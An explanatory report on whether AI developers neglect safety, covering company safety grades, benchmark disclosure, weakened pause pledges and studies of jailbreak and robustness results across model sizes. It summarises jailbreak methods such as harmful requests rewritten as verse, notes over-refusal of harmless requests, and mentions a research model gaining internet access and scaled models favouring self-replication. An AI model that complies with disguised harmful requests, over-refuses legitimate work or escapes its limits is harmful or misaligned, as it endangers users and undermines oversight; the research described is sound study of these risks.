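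Besides commercial pressure, Strauss and colleagues blame the concentration on alignment and testing on a widespread concern with existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. They argue that this concern directs attention to the model itself and away from how people use it. The Future of Life Institute, however, gave companies their worst grades for their preparations against such disasters. A critic who says companies neglect safety may therefore mean that they worry too much about future catastrophes or far too little.

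Delaney and colleagues sorted the 80 safety papers, which companies published before the current generation of models, into 11 categories. Besides the large share on human feedback, 24% were on interpretability (working out what is happening inside a model), 13% on robustness and 11% on safety testing. None dealt with limiting the damage from an AI system that its developer doesn't trust. Output diversity wasn't one of the categories.

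Companies have since started working in some of the empty areas. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has projects on oversight and control and on preventing AI systems from scheming. A list that a reader compiled for Finke includes several posts from Anthropic's alignment blog about models deliberately misaligned so that researchers can study them. Delaney and colleagues had seen little incentive for such work, so either the incentives changed or companies sometimes do safety research without an obvious incentive.

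### Published test results

Companies usually publish a table of benchmark scores when they release a model. Stanford HAI looked for published results from seven leading models on nine well-known capability benchmarks and nine "responsible AI" benchmarks. The second group tests qualities including bias, factual accuracy, resistance to jailbreaks, and whether a model can manipulate someone into paying it money. The totals below are counts of the entries in Stanford HAI's two tables.

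| Model | Capability benchmarks reported (of 9) | Responsible AI benchmarks reported (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |

Developers filled 36 of the 63 places in the capability table and 5 of the 63 in the other. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had more than two responsible AI results. (Grok 4.1 had no results of either kind, so in its case the gap reflects a general lack of reporting.)

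This is strong evidence about disclosure but weak evidence about effort, since developers also run private tests. They may also drop a public benchmark because their models already score near the maximum. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it now tests responses to users in mental distress with simulated conversations that adapt to the model's replies, partly because earlier tests had stopped revealing differences. That is probably a better test than a fixed list of questions, but it would leave a blank in Stanford HAI's table.

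Some of the gap also arises because certain safety tests, unlike mathematics problems, suit only particular settings. A fairness test designed for hiring may be useless in a hospital. Independent organisations that rank models also concentrate on reasoning, coding and mathematics, according to Stanford HAI, even though they aren't trying to sell a chatbot. But differences between settings don't explain the shortage of jailbreak results, because a test of whether a model can be tricked into giving dangerous instructions is relevant to almost any general chatbot. Only GPT-5.2 had a published score on StrongREJECT, one of the best-known tests of this kind.

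Buyers can easily compare most of these models on capability but not on resistance to jailbreaks. Poor disclosure can therefore lead developers to neglect safety, even when it doesn't prove that they already do.

Companies have also become less open in general. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on how much they reveal about their data, computing power, models and effects on the public. Stanford HAI reports that the average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition added new questions and graded Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so the fall partly reflects a harder test and a different group of companies. The fall also isn't specific to safety, since a company may stop describing its training data to hide its methods from rivals or its sources from copyright lawyers.

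### Grades for conduct

The Future of Life Institute tries to judge what companies actually do. For its Summer 2026 index, its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies, using public documents, news reports, benchmark results and the survey. Seven outside experts then each graded the companies in up to six areas, and the institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F 0. Three of the six areas appear below.

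| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D− | F |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | F | C− | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D− | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D− | F |
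| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

Compared with the previous edition in winter 2025, four companies' overall grades fell, one rose and three stayed the same. Mistral was new to this edition. The institute had added indicators on serious incidents and military use, which may account for some of the decline.

The experts graded companies against absolute standards, not against one another, so a C means that they found a company's practices mediocre. Absolute grades are relevant to neglect, which is also about falling short of what the public needs, but they depend heavily on who the experts are. The panel includes the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of two campaigning organisations, and most people who thought the risks were small would have graded more generously. Companies also gain credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence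 until scientists agree that it is safe, although a company could reject that call and still test its models carefully.

The index doesn't grade capability work, so it can't show how companies divide their effort between safety and capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind ranked highest, and companies with fewer resources or weaker models mostly did worse. This is evidence against a crude version of the critics' argument, that the companies competing hardest at the frontier are the most careless. Perhaps richer companies can afford more safety work, or perhaps those trying to catch up neglect safety more. A company's safety practices can also be a poor guide to how its models behave. Z.ai had published no safety framework and got an F for risk assessment, but it scored higher than Meta on current harms, which is graded partly on safety benchmarks.

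### Testing times, promises and pauses

If competition makes developers careless, one of the first signs should be weaker testing before launch. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given testers only days to examine its newest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. OpenAI said automation and other improvements had made testing more efficient. Both accounts could be true, since a computer can run thousands of harmful requests overnight, but people looking for a new kind of attack still need time to think.

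More recently, the Future of Life Institute surveyed companies on the longest continuous period that any outside tester had with their model before release. Two companies answered, and both chose "more than two weeks" rather than the options for more than three or five weeks. OpenAI also said that outside testers had finished their safety tests only after it had made the model widely available to its own staff. No company has published testing times for a series of models, so it isn't possible to say whether testing times have kept getting shorter or whether they shrink when a rival is about to launch.

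Changes to companies' promises are better documented. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own, and some of the four now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a voluntary system eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement.

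Some of the companies' rules now take competitors' actions into account, which is the most direct evidence that competition affects safety decisions. The companies may still have been right to make this change, because a developer that stops alone may let a less careful rival take the lead, and a promise it would never keep does little good. But the original promise was valuable because it would hold even when keeping it put the developer at a disadvantage. The leading companies now say they would support a joint pause. The Future of Life Institute objects that these offers depend on rivals in several countries stopping at the same time and don't specify what would start or end the pause.

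Some people inside the companies share the critics' concerns. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported in February that several experts at OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere had resigned in protest or warned publicly about the technology. In November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", citing its weakened pause commitment among other things. The insiders may know things that outsiders don't, but we can't tell from the resignations or signatures how much any company spends on safety. Anthropic also received the highest grade from the Future of Life Institute's panel, though it was only a C+.

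OpenAI's behaviour in the second half of 2026 is evidence against the view that safety is neglected. In August it paused some of its frontier training while it tightened its safety measures, and Constantin reported that Anthropic saw no need to do the same. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The pauses delayed OpenAI in a close race, and it didn't wait for its competitors to pause too. However, both pauses were short, and the second was a response to a known failure, so it doesn't show that OpenAI puts enough effort into finding failures it hasn't noticed.

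## Do larger models refuse harmful requests less reliably than smaller ones?

Besides their argument about effort, the critics need to show that larger models behave worse than smaller ones. A result for OpenAI's GPT-5 family seems to show this. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) sent 20 harmful requests, written in verse, to 25 models from nine developers. GPT-5-nano, the smallest, gave no harmful answers, GPT-5-mini gave one and the full GPT-5 gave two, for attack success rates of 0%, 5% and 10%. Bisconti and colleagues call this a "scale paradox" and report similar trends in the Claude and Grok families.

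### Twenty requests, then 1,200

Twenty requests are too few to rank these three models. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if two models were equally safe. GPT-5 and nano gave 40 answers between them, and two were harmful, both from GPT-5. Whichever model gave the first harmful answer also gave 19 of the other 39 answers, so the chance that both harmful answers come from one model is 19/39, or about 0.49. Researchers usually want this probability, the p-value, to be below 0.05. With nano at zero, GPT-5 would have needed five harmful answers, or 25%, to meet that threshold.

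Nano's perfect score also doesn't show that it would refuse every such request. A model that complied with 14% of them would still refuse all 20 about one time in 20.

Bisconti and colleagues also ran a much larger test. They took 1,200 harmful requests from the AILuminate benchmark, had a language model turn them into verse, and sent both versions to every model. Three language models judged each answer by majority vote, and people checked a sample of 600. The GPT-5 models came out in the same order as before, at 1.5% for nano, 3.7% for mini and 6.1% for the full model. With this many requests, the gap between nano and the full model is very unlikely to be due to chance (p is far below 0.001). So the critics' example is real, although the test with 20 requests couldn't establish it.

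The pattern doesn't extend to most other model families. Each cell in the table gives the smaller model's attack success rate first and the larger model's second. Several companies don't publish their models' sizes, so the order follows how they position their products.

| Smaller and larger model | Plain (1,200) | In verse (1,200) | In verse (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5: nano, full | 0.8%, 1.1% | 1.5%, 6.1% | 0%, 10% |
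| Claude: Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.1 | 2.3%, 2.0% | 0.6%, 5.5% | 10%, 35% |
| Gemini 2.5: Flash-Lite, Pro | 8.7%, 10.2% | 64.8%, 66.7% | 75%, 100% |
| Mistral: Small 3.2, Large | 22.0%, 20.8% | 65.5%, 69.4% | 80%, 85% |
| Grok 4: Fast, full | 7.8%, 16.0% | 35.6%, 34.4% | 45%, 35% |
| Llama 4: Scout, Maverick | 11.5%, 5.1% | 49.6%, 43.4% | 70%, 70% |
| Qwen3: 32B, Max | 9.7%, 2.9% | 69.1%, 55.4% | 70%, 90% |
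| gpt-oss: 20B, 120B | 3.9%, 0.8% | 23.3%, 8.9% | 65%, 50% |

On the 1,200 requests in verse, the larger model did clearly worse in the GPT-5 and Claude families and clearly better in Llama 4, Qwen3 and gpt-oss. In the other three families the gap was four points or less. Grok's larger model did no worse than the fast one in verse, contrary to what Bisconti and colleagues write, although it did worse on plain requests. Results from only 20 requests can be misleading. Qwen3's larger model did 20 points worse than its smaller one on the set of 20, but almost 14 points better on the set of 1,200.

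The Claude comparison is also less clear than the GPT-5 one. Haiku 4.5 is newer than Opus 4.1, which could explain part of its lead. Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic positions between Haiku and Opus, did worst of the three, at 9.7%.

All of these requests were harmful, so the test can't distinguish a model that detects harm from one that refuses anything unusual, such as a request written as a poem.

### A small gap that missing answers can explain

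Critics could also cite *Cross-Platform Evaluation of Large Language Model Safety in Pediatric Consultations* (Zolfaghari, 2026), which gave three models 300 questions about sick children, some of them from anxious parents who pressed for a firm answer. A safe reply avoided a definite diagnosis, gave no doses and sent the parent to a doctor. A program scored each reply from 0 to 15 by looking for set phrases. The study tested caution with legitimate questions, which is a different skill from refusing harmful ones.

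Mistral 7B averaged 10.39, Llama 3.1 8B 10.36 and the much larger Llama 3.3 70B 9.70. Each small model differs from the large one by about a fifth of a standard deviation (*d* ≈ 0.22), which researchers conventionally call small.

Even this gap seems to come from how Zolfaghari handled errors. The service running the 70B model hit its traffic limits and failed to return 24 of the 300 replies, and Zolfaghari scored each missing reply as zero. Dividing the same points among the 276 replies that did arrive gives

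9.70 × 300 / 276 ≈ 10.54

which is higher than either small model's average. Zolfaghari writes that leaving out the failures doesn't change the conclusions, but the published averages suggest that it reverses the order. The 70B model also gave improper diagnoses least often, in about 6.5% of the replies that arrived, against 7.7% for Llama 8B and 13% for Mistral. A chatbot that doesn't respond is a real problem for a worried parent, but it isn't evidence that a larger model is less careful.

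### Surveys that find no clear trend

Surveys of many models are more informative than comparisons of two or three. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, tested 59 small models from 15 families, with 135 million to 5 billion parameters. They asked each model 70 harmful questions, both directly and in 11 other ways. A classifier that agrees with people about 93% of the time judged the answers. When asked directly, more than a third of the models gave harmful answers to over half of the questions.

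Model size explained very little of the variation in attack success rates. The rank correlation between a model's size and its average attack success rate was +0.11, on a scale from −1 to +1 where positive values mean larger models are less safe. This was not statistically significant (p = 0.51 after correcting for the number of tests). For two of the 12 attack methods, though, the correlations were +0.44 and +0.50, both much stronger than chance would be likely to produce, and success rates were up to 20% higher against larger models.

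The weak average correlation also hides opposite trends within model families. In Llama 3.2, the average attack success rate rose from 29% for the 1-billion-parameter model to 39% for the 3-billion one. In StableLM 2, it fell from 68% for the 1.6-billion chat model to 51% for a 12-billion version that Wang and colleagues added for comparison. On plain questions, the StableLM 2 rate fell much more, from 76% to 19%.

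No model in this survey is close to the size of a flagship model. Jindal, Shrawgi and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, covered a wider range, from Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, up to GPT-4o, but tested only seven models. They had a language model play users with different personalities who tried to elicit sexual content, misinformation or violence, in 900 conversations of up to seven turns with each model. GPT-4o judged all 6,300 conversations, including its own. Jindal and colleagues found no apparent trend in safety with model size.

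Jindal and colleagues also recorded how often each model refused to engage. The Llama 2 models gave harmful replies in about 3% of conversations but refused in about half. GPT-4o gave harmful replies in roughly 6% and refused in roughly 17%. The researchers combined the two rates into an index by multiplying the share of conversations without harm by the share without refusal. The larger model scored higher on this index in the Llama 2 family (49% against 44%) and the Phi-3 family (76% against 68%), while the two Mistral models scored about the same.

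This index is a poor guide to which model is best, since many of the conversations included requests that a model should refuse. A model that refused every request would score zero. The index does, however, show a weakness in rankings based on attack success alone. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) gives a more direct example because it also measures refusals of harmless requests. It reports that gpt-oss-20B had an attack success rate near zero across dozens of languages but refused many harmless requests in every one of them.

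An older survey, *LLMs Lost in Translation* (Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2024), tested about 40 models on 75,000 prompts in five languages, with Meta's Llama Guard 3 as the judge. It found no clear relationship between size and safety among models that had been through post-training. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters beat several with 22 to 32 billion, and the best overall score went to Gemma 2, which has 9 billion. Among base models, the larger ones were more clearly safer. If size itself made models dangerous, larger base models should have been less safe. It looks more as though good post-training can make a small model as safe as a large one.

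### Families in which the larger model is safer

Most newer studies that compare sizes within a family find that the larger model refuses harmful requests more reliably. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026), a controlled study from November, reports that vulnerability falls steeply with size within the Llama and Qwen families. Phi-3.5-mini and Mixtral didn't fit the pattern, so parameter count is an unreliable way to compare models from different families. The judges agreed less often when attack success was high, which makes the exact gaps uncertain, but the larger models still did better in a check for this.

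Disguising the requests raised the odds of a harmful answer (the number of harmful answers for each safe one) for every model in that study, by a factor of about 5 to 18. A model that gave harmful answers to 5% of plain requests would therefore give them to between 22% and 49% of disguised ones.

*How I Aligned Your Model* includes two models from one family, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The larger model usually had the lower attack success rate, for example 5.4% against 21.4% in Belarusian, although it did slightly worse in Bengali. Version 1.5 of the smaller model had a lower rate than the larger one in many languages, including 0.9% in Belarusian, but its rate in Amharic was 17.2%. The new version changed the scores at least as much as the ninefold difference in size did.

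The most detailed results by model size come from Norway. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) compared two model families that a public agency might run on its own computers. The study used 36 five-turn conversation scenarios covering healthcare, public services, language and safety, and repeated each ten times. A large Qwen model acted as the judge, with higher scores meaning safer behavior.

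| Average score out of 100 | 1 billion | 4 billion | 12 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borealis | 4.6 | 27.9 | 42.3 | 43.7 |
| Gemma 3 | 3.8 | 13.7 | 35.3 | 37.6 |

Safety scores rose quickly up to 12 billion parameters and then almost levelled off. The last increase in size changed Borealis's score by 1.4 points, which is less than the normal variation between repeated runs. The scores cover mistakes as well as harmful compliance, so some of the rise probably reflects greater ability.

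A second test by Gautam and colleagues shows how much the answer depends on what a buyer compares. In English, the smallest Qwen3.5 model they tried (4 billion parameters) averaged 68, while Gemma 3 with 27 billion averaged 22. In Norwegian the order flipped, with 23 for the small Qwen and 44 for the large Gemma. Someone who tested only in English would conclude that the small model was far safer, and a Norwegian agency that relied on that result would choose badly. (A version of one of the Qwen models was the judge, which may have helped Qwen against Gemma but can't explain the reversal between languages.)

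Architecture mattered too. One Qwen3.5 model has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3.5 billion at a time. It scored 12 points lower on the English safety scenarios than the 27-billion model, which uses all of its parameters. The less safe model was therefore larger in total but had fewer parameters in use. Gautam and colleagues suspect that the number in use matters more, though this rests on one pair of models.

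This evidence contradicts a general rule that larger models refuse less reliably. Where sizes are public and the larger model has more than about 10 billion parameters, it has usually refused more reliably. GPT-5 is a well-supported exception, and Claude probably is too. Both exceptions appear with disguised requests and nearly disappear with plain ones.

### Can a model understand too much?

A possible reason is that disguised requests work only on models that can interpret them. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that smaller models may fail to interpret a harmful request written as a poem, and so never answer it. They also suggest that a small model may refuse by default when a request is confusing. Wang and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the two positive correlations they found.

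The idea is easier to examine if attack success is split into three parts:

attack success = *u* × *c* × *a*

Here *u* is the share of requests that the model understands, *c* is the share of those that it complies with, and *a* is the share of those that it can answer well enough to be harmful. Suppose a small model understands 40% of disguised requests, complies with 25% of those, and can answer 60% of those well enough to be harmful. Its attack success rate is 6%. If the figures for a large model are 95%, 10% and 95%, its attack success rate is about 9%. The large model looks less safe, even though it refuses 90% of the requests it understands and the small model refuses only 75%.

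Wang and colleagues have some evidence for this. They measured how relevant each answer was to the harmful request, and found that the model families most resistant to complex attacks gave the least relevant answers. Models with more general knowledge tended to be safer on plain questions (a correlation of −0.71) but less safe against two of the more elaborate methods (+0.54 and +0.55). The comparison closest to an experiment is between two versions of Phi-3-mini. The version that can read far longer inputs was 11 to 16 points more vulnerable to the three methods that depend on long inputs.

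Verse also raised the odds of a harmful answer more for the larger model in six of the eight families in Bisconti and colleagues' table. It multiplied the odds by about 6 for GPT-5 but by less than 2 for GPT-5 nano. The six families include Llama 4, Qwen3 and gpt-oss, where the larger model still gave harmful answers less often because it started from a much lower rate. The pattern is weaker in percentage points. For example, verse added 19 points to the rate for gpt-oss-20B and only 8 to the rate for gpt-oss-120B.

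But poor understanding probably doesn't explain GPT-5-nano's refusals. Its successor, GPT-5.4 nano, answers 83% of a set of hard science questions correctly, and a model anywhere near that level can probably follow a short poem that ends in an instruction. Mistral Small 3.2, with 24 billion parameters, understood the same poems well enough to give harmful answers to 65% of them. GPT-5-nano may refuse more readily because OpenAI trained it to or because it is uncertain.

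Researchers could tell these explanations apart fairly easily. They could ask each model to restate disguised requests in plain words, then compare attack success only on the requests that both models restated correctly. They could also put harmless requests into verse. A model that can't follow them would give muddled answers, while one that follows them but is overcautious would refuse. If nano handled the harmless poems as well as GPT-5 did and still refused more of the harmful ones, it would really be the safer model.

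*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) sorts replies to harmful requests in less common languages by type. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, roughly three-quarters of the replies in Lao and Haitian Creole were misunderstandings or evasions about the language, so refusals contributed little to its low rate of harm. For two models with 27 and 31 billion parameters, nearly 97% were refusals. But in Igbo, one of the two larger models gave harmful replies 24.5% of the time, while the other gave none in any of the seven languages. A model that understands a harmful request can give a harmful answer, but whether it does depends on its training.

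### What training changes at the same size

Wang and colleagues also compared models of the same size with different post-training. In most pairs, the model with only supervised fine-tuning was 10–40% more robust than the one that then had preference training as well. MiniCPM, a 2-billion-parameter model, gave harmful answers to plain questions 19% of the time without preference training and 46% of the time with it. Models with preference training often began by refusing and then complied. Wang and colleagues think that raters' preference for helpful answers may have made the models less likely to refuse, because the preference data had too few examples about safety.

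The choice of examples mattered even more in distillation. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that learned from the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, had an average attack success rate of 29%. Two other models of the same size learned from similar teachers but with examples of reasoning about safety, and their rates were 6.7% and 1.6%. The highest of these three rates is about 18 times the lowest. No difference in size within a family in this survey changed the rate by as large a factor, except in families whose smallest models could barely hold a conversation.

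Wang and colleagues caution that most of these comparisons are observational, since public models often differ in ways their developers don't disclose. They also ran one experiment, training three of the weakest models on examples of attacks. Average attack success fell from 58% to 10%, but the models were still almost as vulnerable as before to attacks spread over several turns.

These results support the charge of neglect better than the GPT-5 ranking does. They suggest that some models are unsafe because developers included too few safety examples in training, and that adding more can make a model safer without changing its size. A flagship model could also end up less safe than its smaller relatives if it received more training to be helpful without more training to be safe. OpenAI hasn't published enough about GPT-5 and nano to show whether that happened. Wang and colleagues measured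 the harmfulness, variety and fluency of answers but not how often the safer models refused harmless requests, so adding safety examples may have drawbacks that the improved scores don't show.

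## Do larger models hold up better when their inputs are changed or attacked?

A model that refuses every harmful request can still fail an ordinary user if it isn't robust. It may solve a problem but get it wrong when the user rewords it, or obey an instruction that a stranger has hidden in a web page. Early evidence suggested that some faults of this general kind got worse as models grew, but results from newer models contradict part of that evidence.

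### Three early warnings

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA*, which some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, and tested GPT-2, GPT-3 and similar models on them. The largest models were generally the least truthful. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. A model trained only to continue web text learns popular misconceptions from that text, and a larger model learns them better. Lin and colleagues therefore expected changing the training objective to help more than increasing model size.

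Later training did change the scores, in both directions. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports error rates between 4% and 35% for chat models on four tests, including TruthfulQA. The highest is still below the best model's 42% in 2021, although GPT-4o scored the answers this time. Further training to make the same models sound warmer then raised their error rate on TruthfulQA by 8.4 percentage points, without changing their size.

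In 2022 researchers offered prizes of up to $100,000 for tasks on which larger models do worse, a pattern known as inverse scaling. According to Communications of the ACM's *Bigger, Not Necessarily Better*, no entry showed enough real-world harm to win first or second prize, but 11 won $5,000 each. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one of these tasks, called hindsight neglect. The model must decide whether a bet was worth taking, after seeing worked examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. The bet it must judge is either a good one that lost or a bad one that won. A model can wrongly infer from the examples that it should judge the bet by its result.

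McKenzie (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, lists misleading examples like these as one of four reasons larger models can do worse. The others are repeating memorised text despite instructions, imitating bad patterns in the training data, and solving an easier task than the one in the prompt. But *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that on six of the 11 tasks, performance started to improve again once models were large enough. With one worked example in the prompt, the trend on every task became U-shaped or flat.

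Larger models still do worse than smaller ones on a small share of problems, a pattern called inverse scaling. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 such benchmark problems, which make up between 3.9% and 11.3% of each benchmark. The size of the gap on these problems isn't very informative, because they were selected for being ones that large models get wrong. But requiring short answers reversed the ranking, which suggests that the larger models could solve the problems but made mistakes when they elaborated. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes a related weakness, in tasks where longer reasoning lowers accuracy.

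The third warning, and the most useful to critics, comes from Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on five kinds of task, from addition to graduate-level science, with 15 wordings for each. They sorted answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant, counting refusals, hedges and replies that don't address the question as avoidant. Larger models and those with more post-training got more answers right, but they also avoided far fewer questions, and wrong answers replaced many of the avoidant ones.

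Suppose a small model gets 20 questions out of 100 right, avoids 50 and gets 30 wrong, while a large one gets 50 right, avoids 5 and gets 45 wrong. The large model is more capable, but someone who relies on it gets more false answers. Zhou and colleagues also found that people who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones, and that the models still made mistakes on questions people find easy.

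Post-training was a cause as well as size. Nine of the LLaMA and BLOOM models came in matched pairs, with and without post-training, and the post-trained versions avoided answering much less often and gave wrong answers much more often. Developers had been teaching models to answer, and often penalised hedging. In the study's direct test of robustness, however, larger and post-trained models were more stable when the wording changed, though not at every level of difficulty.

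Zhou and colleagues left out models that reason at length before answering. They later collected examples of the same faults in newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Hand-picked examples can show that a fault survives but not how common it is. In the more recent experiment, GPT-5 answered each question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed, which cut its errors by about two-thirds. This suggests that large models can avoid many wrong answers when they are made to abstain.

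Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, finds a different problem in long answers. Larger models began their answers with up to seven times less of a knowledge gap to a stronger reference model than smaller models did, but their knowledge deteriorated up to 39 times more as the answer went on. The deterioration in smaller models may have been very small, so the 39-fold difference doesn't mean that larger models give worse answers overall. But it suggests that testing only short answers would miss a weakness that grows with model size.

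### Changes that leave the meaning alone

A computer can split the same text into tokens in many ways. The word "time" could be one token or four single-letter tokens, but training almost always uses one standard split. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) gave models randomly split text in 27 languages. The letters stayed the same, so any drop in accuracy came from the splits.

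In the Qwen3 family, larger models lost a smaller share of their normal accuracy on both question answering (MLQA) and school mathematics (MGSM). Multiplying that share by a model's normal accuracy gives the approximate number of points it lost.

| | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLQA: normal accuracy | 47.6% | 58.1% | 65.3% |
| MLQA: relative loss | 14.65% | 12.00% | 10.84% |
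| MLQA: points lost | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| MGSM: normal accuracy | 44.3% | 45.9% | 45.3% |
| MGSM: relative loss | 21.1% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| MGSM: points lost | 9.3 | 9.2 | 7.3 |

On MLQA, all three models lost about seven points. The relative loss shrank only because the larger models had more points to begin with. The mathematics result is better evidence that size helps, because normal accuracy barely changed while the loss fell by two points. Two multiple-choice tests also favoured the 14-billion model over the 8-billion one at similar accuracy. (The smallest model often ignored the instructions on those tests, which made its results unusable.)

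Model family mattered more than size. Across six tests, Llama 3.1 8B lost an average of 24% of its accuracy when text was split randomly, while Qwen3 8B lost 11%. Ghosh and Jyothi then trained the Qwen model on many different splits of the same questions. Its accuracy on randomly split text rose from 71.8% to as much as 74.8%, but its accuracy on normal text rose by a similar amount, so the relative loss stayed at about 8.6%. The training improved the model overall without making it less sensitive to random splits, although Ghosh and Jyothi call it an effective remedy.

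Small changes to an instruction can also expose large differences between models. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares ordinary accuracy with a stricter score that requires success on ten slightly different versions of an instruction. On one type of instruction, GPT-5 fell from 96% to 88%, and Qwen3-32B from 83% to 40%. Part of this gap follows from the difference in ordinary accuracy. If a model follows each version 83% of the time and its failures are independent, it will follow all ten only 16% of the time, so a more accurate model does better on the stricter test even if its failures are no less erratic.

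### Misleading examples

People often show a model a few solved examples before asking their question. If some of the examples are wrong, a robust model should still answer correctly. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, prove a limit on how much harm an adversary can do by shifting the task, though only for a simplified model with one layer:

worst-case error ≤ normal error + C₁ · ρ · √(d/m) + C₂ · ρ² / √N

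plus a small term that shrinks as *N* grows. Here *ρ* is the strength of the attack, *d* is the number of unknowns in the task and *N* is the number of examples. The model's capacity is *m*, the width of each attention head, a component that relates one part of the input to another. C₁ and C₂ don't depend on *m*, *ρ* or *N*. If the middle term dominates, an attack can grow with the square root of *m* before it adds more than a fixed amount of error. A model with four times the capacity can therefore withstand an attack twice as strong.

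But the last term doesn't shrink as the model grows, so the square-root rule can't continue indefinitely. Past a certain size, the guarantee stops improving unless the prompt also contains more examples.

Zhang, Zhang and Liu then tested 21 real models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters by mislabeling some of the examples. They measured the largest share of wrong labels at which a model stayed above 70% accuracy. With eight examples, this share rose from 0.44 to 0.59 as Qwen2.5 models grew from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. With four examples, it was 0.60 for the 3-billion model and 0.57 for the 7-billion one. They flipped at most half of the labels, so the values above 0.5 must be extrapolations.

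Across the 21 models, robustness had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy on clean examples. Much of that correlation comes from how robustness is scored, because a model that can't reach 70% accuracy with correct labels gets about zero. The result therefore supports only the modest conclusion that a model has to be able to do a task before it can do it robustly. Greater size helps small models reach that point, but the test gives little reason to expect further gains beyond 3 billion parameters.

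### When everyone gains but some gain less

Average scores can hide groups of users for whom a model improves slowly. To find these groups, Held, Hall and colleagues trained 255 models, 85 on each of three collections of text (*Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, 2025). At each of several fixed amounts of compute, they varied the balance between model size and amount of text so they could compare the best model from each level.

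A model's error usually falls as a power of the computing used to train it, *F*. If the error for one group is αF^(−β), the ratio of another group's error to it is

G = γF^(Δβ)

where γ is the initial disparity and Δβ is the difference between the two rates of improvement. A positive Δβ means that the second group improves more slowly and falls further behind in relative terms.

For example, suppose the error on American English is 1.0 and falls by half with each tenfold increase in computing, while the error on another dialect is 1.2 and falls by 45%. After one such increase, the errors are 0.50 and 0.66. The model is better for speakers of both dialects, and the difference between the errors has shrunk from 0.20 to 0.16, but their ratio has grown from 1.2 to 1.32. Held and colleagues use the ratio, which emphasises unequal progress.

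Gaps between academic subjects mostly closed. On one collection of text, the humanities began 29% behind science and mathematics and finished within 5%. The pattern was different for dialects. Models improved at predicting text from every country, but not at the same rate. With each tenfold increase in computing, performance relative to American English rose by 0.3–0.5% for Canadian English, but fell by 0.3–0.8% for Nigerian English and 0.5–0.9% for Sri Lankan English. It stayed roughly level for Singapore English.

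The likely reason is how much of each dialect the web contains. Performance improved faster for countries with more English speakers online, with a correlation of at least 0.82. Model size seems to have driven the changes, because training a model of fixed size on more text left the gaps almost unchanged. A developer that relies on scale alone will leave Nigerian users further behind, even without meaning to.

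Held and colleagues also measured the probability that models assigned to answers matching various risky behaviours. Answers favouring self-improvement, influence over people and self-replication became more likely with scale, while those involving scheming or resisting correction stayed level or became less likely. The researchers think that some risks grow with competence, but that adversarial ones need some further pressure to appear. These models had no post-training, and even the largest was trained with less than a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3, so the finding is a poor guide to how a modern agent will act.

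### Safety classifiers

Many products use a separate model to decide whether to block a request. Critics can cite this task as another case where small models appear to outperform larger ones. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten such classifiers on 935 prompts that they should block and 510 that they should allow.

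| | Overall accuracy | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 62.4% | 44.9% | 94.3% |
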